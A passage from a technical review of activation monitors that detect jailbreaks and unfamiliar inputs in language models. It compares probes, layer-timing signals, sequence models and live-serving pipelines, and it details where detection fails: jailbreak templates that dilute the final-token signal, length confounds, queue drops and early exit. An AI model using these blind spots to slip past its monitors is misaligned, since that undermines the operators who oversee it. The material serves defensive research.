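The advantage is largest on the near problems, where the baselines on Llama2-7B are little better than guessing. Even there, catching 95% of the unfamiliar problems meant flagging 28% of the familiar ones. Smoothing, which should reduce the effect of outliers along the path, badly degraded the score in one of the four tests.

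The TV Score isn't a settling score either, because it ignores where in the network the movement happens. But another measurement in the same study does concern timing. In Llama2-7B, the average vectors changed little from one layer to the next until about layer 20. The changes then grew, but they soon became small again on familiar problems and stayed large on unfamiliar ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the pattern on familiar problems early stabilisation, and they attribute it to the model having mostly finished its reasoning by then.

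This is some of the best evidence that models settle late on unfamiliar text. However, the model had just been fine-tuned on a narrow set of easy problems, so the unfamiliar problems were also harder. The score also correlated only weakly with whether the model's answers were right (rank correlation of about 0.16).

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested movement scores on more ordinary text, mainly with the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Here, "unfamiliar" means different from the reference traffic, whether or not the model saw similar text in training. One score is a version of the TV Score computed on the input instead of the answer, without fine-tuning the model. Another combines the spread of the token vectors with their largest shift between layers. A third uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how far nine features are from normal. These features include changes in the vectors'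 direction and the balance between attention and the multilayer perceptrons.

Saghir then sorted the texts by length and kept equal numbers of normal and unusual ones in each band. This table shows the AUROCs before and after matching:

| Unusual texts | Adapted TV Score | Spread and shift | Nine features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic chat messages | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
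| Jailbreaks | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.765 → 0.850 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.379 → 0.395 |
| Spam messages | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

The second score seems to have detected spam and jailbreaks mostly by their length. The nine features do better on these inputs, but Saghir selected them using the same examples. On new examples, their AUROC was 0.657 for jailbreaks and 0.742 for spam. The jailbreaks also came from different sources than the harmless prompts, and matching by length can't correct for that difference.

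Depth may not be needed to detect some kinds of unfamiliar text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) improved detection by combining the vectors of individual tokens without simply averaging them. This reduced the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarisation task, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on a translation task.

### Early or late?

The designer of a timing monitor must decide whether early or late settling should raise an alarm. The argument for late settling is that unfamiliar inputs are hard. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured prediction depth in image classifiers by taking a vote on the class among the 30 most similar training images at each layer. Predictions for confusing and mislabelled images settled late. Predictions that settled early were more often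 right, and copies of the network trained on different samples of the data were more likely to agree on them.

But on some images that settled early, the copies mostly agreed on the same wrong class. Shortcuts could cause such errors. If most cows in the training photos stand on grass, a classifier may learn to recognise the grass, and a photo of a camel on a lawn could settle early as a cow. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) uses prediction depth to find harmful shortcuts during training, on the reasoning that the first layers learn easy features early on.

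A language model might make a similar mistake. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use early layers for easier tasks, such as identifying the valid options in a multiple-choice question, and later layers to recall facts. If an unfamiliar question requires a fact the model doesn't have, the later layers may leave an early guess unchanged.

Whether wrong answers appear earlier or later than right ones can even depend on the lens. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama2-7B-chat for the same facts in different words and compared the wordings that produced right answers with those that produced wrong ones. Wrong answers became visible earlier than right ones through the tuned lens (before layer 20) but later through the logit lens (only in the last two layers). A classifier trained on the whole curve across layers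 still separated right answers from wrong ones with 88% accuracy.

These were failures on facts the model had learned, not on unfamiliar questions. In a sample of the failures, only about half named a wrong person, place or thing. The others were evasive or irrelevant, such as a reply that began with "not clear". Function words like "not" tend to become readable early for both right and wrong answers, which may explain part of the tuned-lens result.

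A monitor could avoid choosing a direction by flagging both unusually early and unusually late settling. If normal settling layers follow a bell curve, keeping the false-positive rate at 1% means raising the threshold only from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations. This fails, however, if the unfamiliar inputs vary less than the normal ones. Take these invented settling layers:

| | Settling layers | Mean | Distances from the normal mean |
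|---|---|---:|---|
| Normal prompts | 14, 17, 23, 26 | 20 | 6, 3, 3, 6 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 21, 22, 22, 23 | 22 | 1, 2, 2, 3 |

The unfamiliar prompts settle later on average, but every one of them settles at least as close to 20 as every normal prompt. A detector that flags large distances from 20 would get an AUROC of 0.06, and one that flags only late settling would get 0.53.

Saghir found this pattern in real data, though with the nine features rather than settling layers. On new examples of hateful tweets, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, while a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features. The hateful group's centre lay further from the reference than the normal group's, but the hateful tweets formed a tighter cluster, so their individual distances tended to be smaller. When Saghir gave the two groups the same spread, the AUROC rose to 0.545.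 For spam, which was more spread out than normal messages, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636.

The reversal also appeared in toxic news comments and ironic tweets, but in ten further comparisons, five AUROCs were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. Measuring the distance to the ten nearest normal examples didn't correct the reversal for ironic tweets. Using labelled examples to choose the direction for each task raised the average AUROC on the four original tasks from 0.575 to 0.625, but an operator can do that only if they already have examples of the unfamiliar inputs.

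## Checking whether timing adds anything to an ordinary probe

An operator with labelled examples can train an ordinary probe on them, so timing is worth measuring only if it catches attacks that the probe misses. A fair test compares timing with a linear probe on one well-chosen layer, at the same false-positive rate and on data from a source new to both detectors.

### What a fair comparison requires

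The comparison needs a good probe. Its developer should use validation data to choose the layer rather than default to the middle or the top, but other choices can matter more. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, much more than the layer did.

The probe alone and the probe with timing should be compared at the same false-positive rate, because almost any second alarm will catch something. Suppose a probe flags 3% of harmless prompts and a timing alarm flags another 2%. Together they catch more attacks than the probe alone, but so would the same probe with a lower threshold. In *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026), the best single-layer probe caught 56.4% of unsafe prompts at a false-positive rate of 3% and 68.6% at 5%. The timing alarm would have to raise the share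 of unsafe prompts caught by about 12 percentage points just to do as well as lowering the threshold.

Testing on prompts from a new source matters even more. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each collection in turn. In three other models, it fell from over 0.99 to between 0.829 and 0.920. Most of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well just by recognising which collection a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the collection from the same vectors with 89% accuracy.

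False-positive rates don't carry over to new sources either. At the same threshold, Fomin's probes flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one held-out harmless collection and 17.4% of the emails in another. Two detectors that flag equal shares of familiar harmless prompts may flag very different shares of unfamiliar ones, so researchers have to measure the rates again on each new source.

### A safety margin at every layer

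Sim and Park ran the most direct comparison between the level of a safety signal and its movement through the layers. They used nine chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts. At every layer, they reduced the final token's vector to a margin, which is positive if the prompt looks safe and negative if it looks unsafe. They computed it in three ways:

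- the distance to the average unsafe prompt minus the distance to the average safe one
- the average distance to the eight nearest unsafe prompts minus the same for the eight nearest safe ones
- the score of a linear probe trained at that layer

Each method gives one margin per layer. Sim and Park summarised each list of margins with 13 numbers, which fall into three groups. Suppose that a model has six layers and that a prompt's margins are 0.5, 0.2, −0.1, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.6:

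| Group | Size | Examples, with their values for this prompt |
|---|---:|---|
| Level | 7 | Final margin (−0.6); share of layers with a negative margin (4 of 6) |
| Change between layers | 2 | Total movement towards the unsafe side (1.2) |
| Shape | 4 | First layer with a negative margin (the third of the six); total distance moved (1.3) |

The first layer with a negative margin is a timing measurement because it records a depth. However, it marks where the prompt starts to look unsafe rather than where the prediction settles.

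A logistic regression combined all 39 numbers into one score. Sim and Park also trained it on each group separately, and repeated the tests with one benchmark held out at a time. The last column covers only BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, three benchmarks that they had designated as hard in advance:

| Features | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, held-out benchmark | True-positive rate at 5% false positives, hard held-out benchmarks |
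|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Level | 0.954 | 0.898 | 29.8% |
| Change | 0.900 | 0.795 | 27.2% |
| Shape | 0.851 | 0.776 | 16.7% |
| Level and change | 0.955 | 0.898 | 30.4% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 | 29.1% |

Change and shape added almost nothing once the classifier had the level. Across 23,481 predictions on familiar benchmarks, adding them corrected 108 mistakes and introduced 62 new ones.

Sim and Park never tested the crossing layer by itself, even in the appendices, so this isn't quite a test of timing. The crossing layer alone probably wouldn't have scored much above 0.851 on familiar benchmarks, since the classifier for the shape group could have ignored the other shape features. Their definition also blurs the measurement a little, because a prompt whose margin never turns negative gets the number of the last layer, the same value as a prompt that turns unsafe only there.

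The level group also contains some timing information, because it includes the share of layers where the margin is negative. If a margin in a 32-layer model is positive in the first 12 layers and negative in the other 20, the crossing layer can be worked out from that share. The same is true for any prompt that crosses only once, so some of the 0.954 may come from timing. Dropping the share of negative layers from the level group would show how much.

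Even so, there isn't much improvement for timing to explain. The best single-layer probe already reached an AUROC of 0.941 on familiar benchmarks. The gap is wider at low false-positive rates and on new benchmarks, as these averages over the nine models show:

| Detector | Caught at 1% false positives | At 3% | At 5% | AUROC, held-out benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single-layer probe | 34.1% | 56.4% | 68.6% | 0.842 |
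| Class-average direction, all layers | 28.0% | 46.6% | 57.4% | 0.889 |
| Sequence model of layer-to-layer changes | 35.8% | 56.7% | 69.4% | 0.897 |
| Linear probe scores, all layers | 38.5% | 64.1% | 74.7% | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite (all 39 numbers) | 40.9% | 64.3% | 75.0% | 0.898 |

Geometry-Lite catches about 8 percentage points more than the single-layer probe at 3% false positives. But combining every layer's probe score, with no features for change or shape, does almost as well, so most of the gain comes from reading more layers. At 1% false positives, the results are inconsistent across models. Geometry-Lite caught far more than the single-layer probe in the smallest Llama model (42.0% against 22.9%) but less in the largest Gemma model (28.9% against 36.9%).

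The benefit varies widely across new benchmarks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts, Geometry-Lite raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.990, but on BeaverTails it raised it only from 0.754 to 0.763. On ToxicChat, which consists of real user messages, the class-average direction did best, with an AUROC of 0.877 compared with 0.798 for Geometry-Lite.

On the three hard benchmarks, the simplest margin, which uses only the distances to the average safe and unsafe prompts, was the most reliable. With that margin alone, the classifier caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts at 5% false positives, compared with 29.1% when it had all three margins. The linear margins separated the two classes much more sharply in training but kept only 31% of that separation on the hard held-out benchmarks, while the class-average margins kept nearly 95% of theirs. For an operator who expects unfamiliar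 traffic, using a simpler margin may help more than adding a timing feature.

### More layers or movement between layers

The sequence model in the last table barely beat the single-layer probe on familiar benchmarks but matched Geometry-Lite on new ones, which seems to favour movement across layers. Sim and Park adapted the model from a method in *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026), which argues that what each layer adds to a vector is more informative than the vector itself.

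Damirchi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a question followed by a possible answer and recorded what every layer added at every token. They then trained an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary, to predict from these recordings whether the answer was right. They trained it on one collection of questions at a time and tested it on others. For each of the eight training collections, its average accuracy on the other collections was 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points higher than that of a linear probe at the middle layer.

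One result behind those averages looks wrong. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which is higher than the 85.1% scored by the LSTM trained on BoolQ itself. Leaving BoolQ out reduces the ARC-Challenge LSTM's average lead over the probe from 8.8 points to 4.2.

They also changed the classifier's input to find out what mattered. These are the average accuracies on collections that the classifier had not trained on:

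| Input | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, middle layer | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Changes at one layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Changes at the final token, all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| All changes, order discarded | 73.2% | 72.7% |
| All changes, in order | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| All vectors instead of changes, in order | 83.6% | 76.6% |

Order seems to matter here, since discarding it lowered performance by 3.6 to 6.1 points. But the comparison discarded the order of both the tokens and the layers, so it can't show which of the two matters. The version without order also used a different kind of network, which may have affected the result.

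The last row weakens the case for using changes, because the LSTM did at least as well on the vectors themselves. With a third training collection, OpenBookQA, the LSTM did better on the changes, at 76.8% against 69.9%. On a test of toxic text from a new source, the two versions differed by only 0.4 to 2.2 points in four models, and both beat the linear probe in all four. Reading many layers and tokens clearly helped, but replacing vectors with changes did not help consistently.

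Using the changes between layers doesn't remove information about position. A network that receives every change can add them up to get the top vector minus the starting one. The final token of a chat prompt is usually the same for every prompt, so its starting vector is too. A sequence model of changes can therefore recover nearly the whole top vector, and good results from it don't prove that movement is the signal.

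Damirchi and colleagues tested simpler measures of movement that are closer to what a timing monitor would compute: the size of each layer's change, how that size varied, and how sharply the direction turned. These measures did worse. The size of the change was the best of the three, but none consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own answers.

Reading several layers without measuring movement has become common. The deception probes of Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues read six layers at fixed depths. Liu, He and colleagues built a detector called Sentinel that reads five to eight layers, described in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They trained a probe at every layer and measured how its scores responded to different disguises, such as a sentence saying that the request is fictional. They kept layers that separated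 harmful from harmless prompts well but responded differently to the disguises. A small classifier reads those layers' vectors together.

Sentinel uses this design because different layers miss different harmful prompts. In Qwen3-4B, the early layers still detected most harmful prompts that began with a claim to be fictional, but the last layers missed most of them. The depth at which the signal fades could be a timing measurement, but Sentinel doesn't use it that way.

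Sentinel was 91.2% accurate on jailbreaks, compared with 66.5–71.8% for three other detectors that use the model's internals. It was trained on sexually explicit image descriptions and harmless scenes of home life, so the jailbreaks came from a new source. But Liu and colleagues describe all 5,000 prompts in this test as jailbreaks, in which case the accuracy would be the share that Sentinel flagged and would not measure false alarms. Fomin used what appears to be the same collection and counted only 40% of it as malicious.

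Sentinel did badly on a second test collection, Labelled, which does include harmless text. Its accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B was 84.3%, but the published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the examples were harmful, so flagging everything would have been about as accurate. They also imply that Sentinel flagged roughly 96% of the harmless examples. With the threshold moved to allow 1% false positives, Sentinel caught 5–26% of the harmful examples, depending on the model.

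Liu and colleagues don't report how Sentinel compares with its best single layer on ordinary data. They do show that reading several layers instead of one makes the detector harder to evade for an attacker who knows how it works. That is a good reason to read more layers, but the benefit doesn't depend on timing.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* also presents movement through the layers as the signal, and its detector had the best AUROC in 31 of 40 combinations of model and attack. The main comparisons were with other detectors that need no examples of jailbreaks, so the results are relevant to an operator with no labelled attacks but don't show whether the detector would add anything to a well-trained probe.

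### Unsafe text earlier in the prompt

Most of these detectors read only one position, and the choice can greatly affect their detection rate. On one collection of harmful requests, Fomin's probe caught 43% at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the last template token. On a collection of prompt injections sent by email, it caught 71% at the user's last token and 29% at the last template token.

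*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examined what a probe at the final token misses. Doda trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on 900 prompts that placed harmful requests from outside the training data inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play or other misleading text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 95.0% of the plain requests but only 72.2% of the same kind of request inside a template. It caught over 96% of plain requests from two other collections, so the template, rather than the new source of requests, probably caused the drop. Giving the probe 16 times as many internal dimensions raised detection only to 78.0% on Llama and lowered it on OLMo3-7B.

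Doda next ran the same probe at every token of the missed jailbreaks. A text search found the original request inside the template in 279 of the 696 misses across three models, and the probe fired somewhere within the request in all 279. On Llama, the probe's peak score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the final token. Doda concludes that the probe could detect the evidence earlier in the prompt but no longer could by the end.

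Using the highest score at any position instead caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. On Llama, the average peak score for those questions was also 0.998, so a high peak is weak evidence that the probe recognised a harmful request.

Taking the maximum fails partly because it gives the probe many chances to be wrong. If a probe misfired independently on 2% of tokens, it would misfire at least once on 87% of 100-token prompts. Doda's probe was also trained only on final tokens, so there was no reason to expect its scores at other positions to be well calibrated.

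Taking a maximum can work better in a probe designed for it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) proposes probes that learn how to score each token and then take the highest scores, so that a short harmful passage isn't diluted in a long text. Another version takes the highest average over any run of neighbouring tokens, which reduces the effect of one mistakenly high score. Averaging over the whole prompt can work badly. When Liu and colleagues replaced the final token's vector with the average over all tokens, accuracy on one set of disguised prompts fell by about 60 percentage points, to 33%.

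Doda instead modelled the whole sequence of tokens in the user's message:

1. Compress each token's vector to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most.
2. Fit a hidden Markov model to the plain harmful prompts. This treats each token as coming from one of two unobserved states, each with its own typical vectors, and learns how often one state follows another.
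3. Fit a second hidden Markov model to the harmless prompts.
4. Compare how well the two models explain a new prompt.

The score for a message of T tokens with compressed vectors z is

s = (1/T) [ log p(z | harmful) − log p(z | harmless) ]

If a four-token message has a log probability of −10 under the harmful model and −14 under the harmless one, its score is 1. Dividing by the number of tokens, T, stops long messages from getting large scores just because they have more terms to add. Doda chose the threshold using only plain prompts, without any jailbreaks or XSTest questions.

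| Model | Jailbreaks caught, final-token probe | Jailbreaks caught, sequence model | Harmless XSTest flagged, final-token probe | Harmless XSTest flagged, sequence model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model caught 90–95% of the jailbreaks that the probe had missed. The false-positive rates don't match, but the sequence model still does better on these prompts, because raising the probe's threshold until it flagged only 9.5% of the XSTest questions on Llama could only lower its detection rate from 72.2%.

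Length may explain part of this improvement. Longer messages tended to get higher scores within five of the six groups that Doda checked, with rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.48. A template makes a request longer, while XSTest questions are short, so scoring longer prompts higher would help the sequence model on both kinds. The correlations are too weak for length to fully explain the scores within a group, but length could still have a large effect between groups. The entropy trends in *What Intermediate Layers Know* also follow a signal across positions, so length may affect them too.

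The test also has no control group of harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, so the model may be detecting the templates. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose the probe's failures, not as a detector ready for use, and leaves length-controlled tests to future work.

### Depth and position

Sim and Park found little value in movement across layers, while Doda found a large benefit from reading across the text. These results are compatible because Sim and Park examined many layers at the final token. If a template prevents that token from receiving a clear signal of harm, reading more layers there may not recover the signal. The vectors at the request's own tokens can still contain the signal, because later text can't change them.

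Reading more layers can catch some disguised requests that a probe would otherwise miss, as the large gain on WildJailbreak shows. Sim and Park tested the extra layers separately from the changes in signal between layers, and found that the extra layers help but the changes add almost nothing. No equivalent comparison exists for token positions in jailbreak prompts. Doda's sequence model reads more tokens than the probe, keeps more of each vector and takes account of their order, and any of these could explain the improvement.

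Extra positions don't always help, either. Damirchi and colleagues found that reading all tokens at one layer was no better than an ordinary probe, but reading all layers at the final token was better. This may be because their inputs ended with the answer that the classifier had to judge, so the final token was right next to it. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the template can put a lot of misleading text between the request and the final token.

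Neither Doda nor Sim and Park tested a pure timing score against a probe. To test depth, a researcher could add only the index of the first unsafe layer to the best single-layer probe, and compare that with adding only the number of unsafe layers. If both versions catch the same attacks from a new source at the same false-positive rate, the order of the layers contributes nothing. To test position, a researcher could shuffle the token vectors within each prompt before fitting and testing Doda's sequence model. If detection on Llama stayed near 98% with no more false alarms, the benefit would come from reading more of the prompt, not from the order in which the signal rises and falls.

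## Running the monitor on live traffic

A live monitor has to check every request while the user waits, and nearly all of them are harmless. A timing signal must therefore require little computation and rarely be wrong.

### The cost of reading the layers

An ordinary forward pass of Llama-3-8B, which runs the model for one token, takes about 7.5 billion multiplications. That is one for each of its 8 billion parameters, except the roughly 0.5 billion in the table where it looks up each token's starting vector. Attention adds some more when the text is long.

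One logit-lens readout multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with a column for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary:

4,096 × 128,256 ≈ 0.53 billion

Reading all 32 layers takes 16.8 billion multiplications, a little over twice as many as the forward pass. The tuned lens adds about 3% to that, because its correction at each layer is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. A linear probe takes 4,096 multiplications per layer.

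| Reading at one token | Multiplications | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logit lens, all 32 layers | 16.8 billion | 224% |
| Logit lens, every fourth layer | 4.2 billion | 56% |
| Logit lens, 20 candidate tokens, all layers | 2.6 million | 0.035% |
| Linear probe, all layers | 131,072 | 0.0017% |
| Linear probe, one layer | 4,096 | 0.00005% |

The lens readings that use less compute lose information. Reading every fourth layer locates the settling layer only to within four layers. With a list of 20 candidates such as "Sure" and "Sorry", the monitor can detect when one overtakes another, but not whether some other word ranks above them all. The monitor also can't apply the threshold rule with such a list, because the rule needs probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

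Under the last-change rule, the monitor can start at the final layer and read downwards until the prediction changes, then skip the remaining layers without affecting the result. If a token settles at layer 27, the monitor needs to compute readouts only at layers 30 to 26, because the model has already computed the one at layer 31. This saves the most computation in models whose predictions settle late.

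Reading fewer positions saves even more computation. For example, a request with a 500-token prompt and a 300-token reply requires about 5.7 trillion multiplications from the model. Decoding all 32 layers at every token adds 234% to that. Decoding them only at the first 50 tokens of the reply adds 15%, and decoding them only at the final token of the prompt adds 0.3%.

These counts overstate the delay when a server has few users. The graphics processor then spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and it can fetch the output matrix once and apply it to all 32 vectors. On a busy server, arithmetic takes up more of the time, so the counts estimate the delay more accurately.

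### False alarms and a second check

Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 75% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, about what the multi-layer probes of Sim and Park achieved on familiar benchmarks. In a million prompts, it catches 750 of the 1,000 attacks and flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. The share of its alarms that are right is

750 / (750 + 49,950) ≈ 1.5%

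Blocking every flagged prompt would stop about 67 harmless prompts for each attack. But the detector narrows a million prompts to 50,700, so it could be useful as a first filter before a slower, more accurate check.

Suppose the second check catches 96% of the attacks it sees and flags 1% of the harmless prompts. For a million prompts, the results are:

| First filter | Prompts sent to the second check | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
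|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000,000 | 960 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Catches 75%, flags 5% | 50,700 | 720 | 500 | 59% |
| Catches 95%, flags 20% | 200,750 | 912 | 1,998 | 31% |

The second check can't catch attacks that the filter misses, so a filter should usually have a lower threshold than an alarm that blocks prompts by itself. The looser filter in the table catches 192 more attacks than the stricter one and still sends only a fifth of the traffic to the second check.

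The table assumes the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If role play causes errors in both, the second check might flag 10% of the harmless prompts that the first filter sends to it. With the stricter filter, false alarms would then rise from 500 to about 5,000, and only 13% of the final alarms would be correct. Operators should therefore measure the second check's error rate on prompts that the filter has flagged.

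The filter must also use less compute than the checks it avoids. A second model of the same size could read the whole conversation with roughly the compute of one forward pass over it. Decoding every layer at every token takes more than twice that, so checking everything without the filter would take less compute. A timing filter makes sense only at a few positions or with a few candidate tokens.

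The operator could also reverse the order, using a probe to screen all traffic and applying the lens only to what the probe flags. If the probe flags 5% of conversations, decoding every layer at every token in them adds about 12% to the total computation. The operator must also either rerun the model on those conversations or store their vectors, which take up about 210 megabytes for an 800-token conversation at two bytes per number.

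### Detection while the model writes

*TrajGuard*, published in April 2026, monitors the reply with a cheap filter and a costlier check:

1. At each of eight selected layers, it measures the new token's Mahalanobis distance from typical harmless instructions and from typical malicious ones. The first distance minus the second is the risk at that layer.
2. It smooths the risk over the last eight tokens, averages the layers and blends the result into a running score.
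3. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and the model itself judges whether the request and the partial reply are harmful.
4. If the verdict is "unsafe", the reply ends there. Otherwise the score resets and the reply continues.

The running score at token t is

pₜ = α r̄ₜ + (1 − α) pₜ₋₁

where r̄ₜ is the smoothed risk and α sets how quickly old evidence fades. This score measures how close the reply is to malicious text, not how deep in the network anything happens. Timing enters only through the requirement that the risk persist.

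The researchers tested it with 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | With TrajGuard | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 2% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 4% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% | 87% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% | 93% |

The reported defence rate of 95% is the share of all attempts that failed, including the roughly 35% that would have failed without TrajGuard. TrajGuard reduced the number of successful attacks by about 92%.

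The monitor usually stopped an attack after 18–33 tokens of the reply, roughly a sentence or two. It stopped DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fiction, after 86 tokens on average. If the operator streams replies word by word, the user would already have seen that much text. Holding back the latest 40 tokens would prevent this in the average case for most of the attacks, but every reply would start later.

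The second check cut TrajGuard's increase in the false-positive rate on harmless prompts from 18.4 percentage points to 1.0. It also caused nearly all the delay, since the filter alone added 0.8 milliseconds per reply and the full system added 190. The filter triggered the second check an average of 0.06 times per prompt on ordinary instructions, but 0.47 times on XSTest's dangerous-sounding questions. The reported false-positive rate of under 1.5% is only the increase on XSTest over a baseline of 37%, which presumably reflects safe questions that undefended Vicuna already refuses.

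A method from May 2026 needs no access to the layers at all. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, use only the scores that the model gives to vocabulary tokens at its output. At each step of the reply, they compute

Sₜ = mean score of compliance words − mean score of refusal words

using the ten highest-scoring words from each of two fixed lists. The crossing time is the first token at which Sₜ falls below zero, where refusal words take the lead. If the first four values are 1.2, 0.5, −0.4 and −1.0, the crossing time is 3.

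This score does measure timing, as a position in the text. Failed jailbreaks tend to cross early, while successful ones tend to cross late or never. In one pair of attacks on Mistral with the same harmful question, the failed attack crossed at token 5 and the successful one at token 42. Over 720 replies from four models, the crossing time separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.784. The average of Sₜ over the first five tokens did about as well, at 0.771, so the crossing time may add little information beyond that average.

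That AUROC compares jailbreaks with other jailbreaks, but a monitor has to distinguish them from harmless traffic. Harmless requests, such as how to bake bread, should not push the model towards refusal either, so a late crossing may just mean that the model is answering one of these requests.

Park and colleagues also tested a rule, derived from the crossing time, for stopping a reply early. It cut attack success from 39.6% to 13.1% overall, but the effect depended on the attack:

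| Model | GCG suffix | DeepInception | Multi-turn manipulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama | 8.3% → 1.7% | 55.0% → 8.3% | 5.0% → 5.0% |
| Mistral | 56.7% → 53.3% | 80.0% → 0.0% | 5.0% → 5.0% |
| Qwen | 76.7% → 8.3% | 58.3% → 5.0% | 40.0% → 40.0% |
| Gemma | 33.3% → 11.7% | 38.3% → 0.0% | 18.3% → 18.3% |

The rule stopped none of the successful attacks that built up over several turns. It raised no false alarms on plain harmless questions, but that figure doesn't cover harmless requests inside a jailbreak template.

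The method adds almost no computation for whoever runs the model, because the model computes these scores anyway. An outside customer may not be able to use it, because it requires either all the scores or the log probabilities of the chosen words. The short list of top tokens that many services return isn't enough.

### Fitting a monitor into the serving software

Production servers batch many users' requests into each forward pass, and the batch changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that matches each vector to its request and passes it to a probe. An inline probe runs before generation continues and can stop the reply, while an asynchronous probe runs separately and doesn't delay it.

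An inline probe adds a delay roughly equal to the number of vectors it reads per token multiplied by the time to copy and score each one. The delay depends on how many layers and positions the operator selects, not on the size of the model. In the vLLM serving engine, a stop takes effect at least one token late. If the engine waits for a slow probe, every request in the batch waits too.

Asynchronous reading could make a timing monitor report the wrong depth. Undercurrent creates one record per layer per token, and its default queue holds 32 records, so a monitor that reads all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B fills the queue with a single token. If the monitor falls behind, the default policy discards the oldest records, which could remove a token's early layers and leave the later ones. With a probe at one layer, discarded records would only mean some missed tokens. A timing monitor would need a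 longer queue and a check that every layer's record has arrived.

Another risk is reading the wrong vector. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer returns the multilayer perceptron's output separately from the residual stream, so Khatri had to add the two together. A lens applied to the perceptron's output alone would decode only part of the state. Measuring arrival is harder still, because Ferrando and Voita's method needs the contribution from each earlier token. Undercurrent can supply attention's total output at each layer, but an operator would have to compute the individual contributions separately.

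### When the baseline moves

Even a correctly installed monitor can become inaccurate as the model or its traffic changes. The researchers behind *TrajGuard* expect that specialised fields, such as medicine and law, and new attacks may require periodic recalibration. A timing monitor has further reasons to drift:

| Change | Likely effect | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Predictions settle earlier or later, and the lens may fit less well | Settling layers shift on many kinds of prompt |
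| Quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) | Small errors reverse the order of nearly tied words | The last-change rule gives new depths while the threshold rule barely moves |
| New chat template | Information reaches the final token by a different route | Measurements before the reply jump on the day of the change |
| Early exit | The upper layers no longer run for some tokens | Settling layers pile up at the exit layer |

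Wei and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning delayed settling in Qwen3-4B supports the first row. The other rows follow from how the measurements work.

Early exit causes the most direct conflict, because the monitor needs the layers the operator is trying to skip. If Llama-3-8B stops at layer 20, nobody can tell whether layer 25 would have changed the answer. Some systems fill the skipped layers with copies of the last computed vector. Every later readout then agrees, so the token looks as if it settled by layer 20.

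A small shift in settling layers can change the false-positive rate substantially. Suppose settling layers follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 3, and the threshold flags the latest 5%. If an update raises the mean by one layer, the false-positive rate nearly doubles to 9.5%. If it lowers the mean by one layer, the rate falls to 2.4%. The drop is easier to overlook because fewer alarms look like an improvement, but attacks that settle late may also have moved below the threshold.

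An operator can detect this by running a fixed set of harmless prompts after every change. With 100 such prompts, the standard error of the mean is 0.3 layers, small enough to reveal a one-layer shift. If the scores on the fixed set move, the model or the software has changed. If they stay the same while alarms on live traffic rise, the users' prompts have changed, perhaps because students are sending harder maths before an exam or someone is attacking the system.

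### Activation monitors in production

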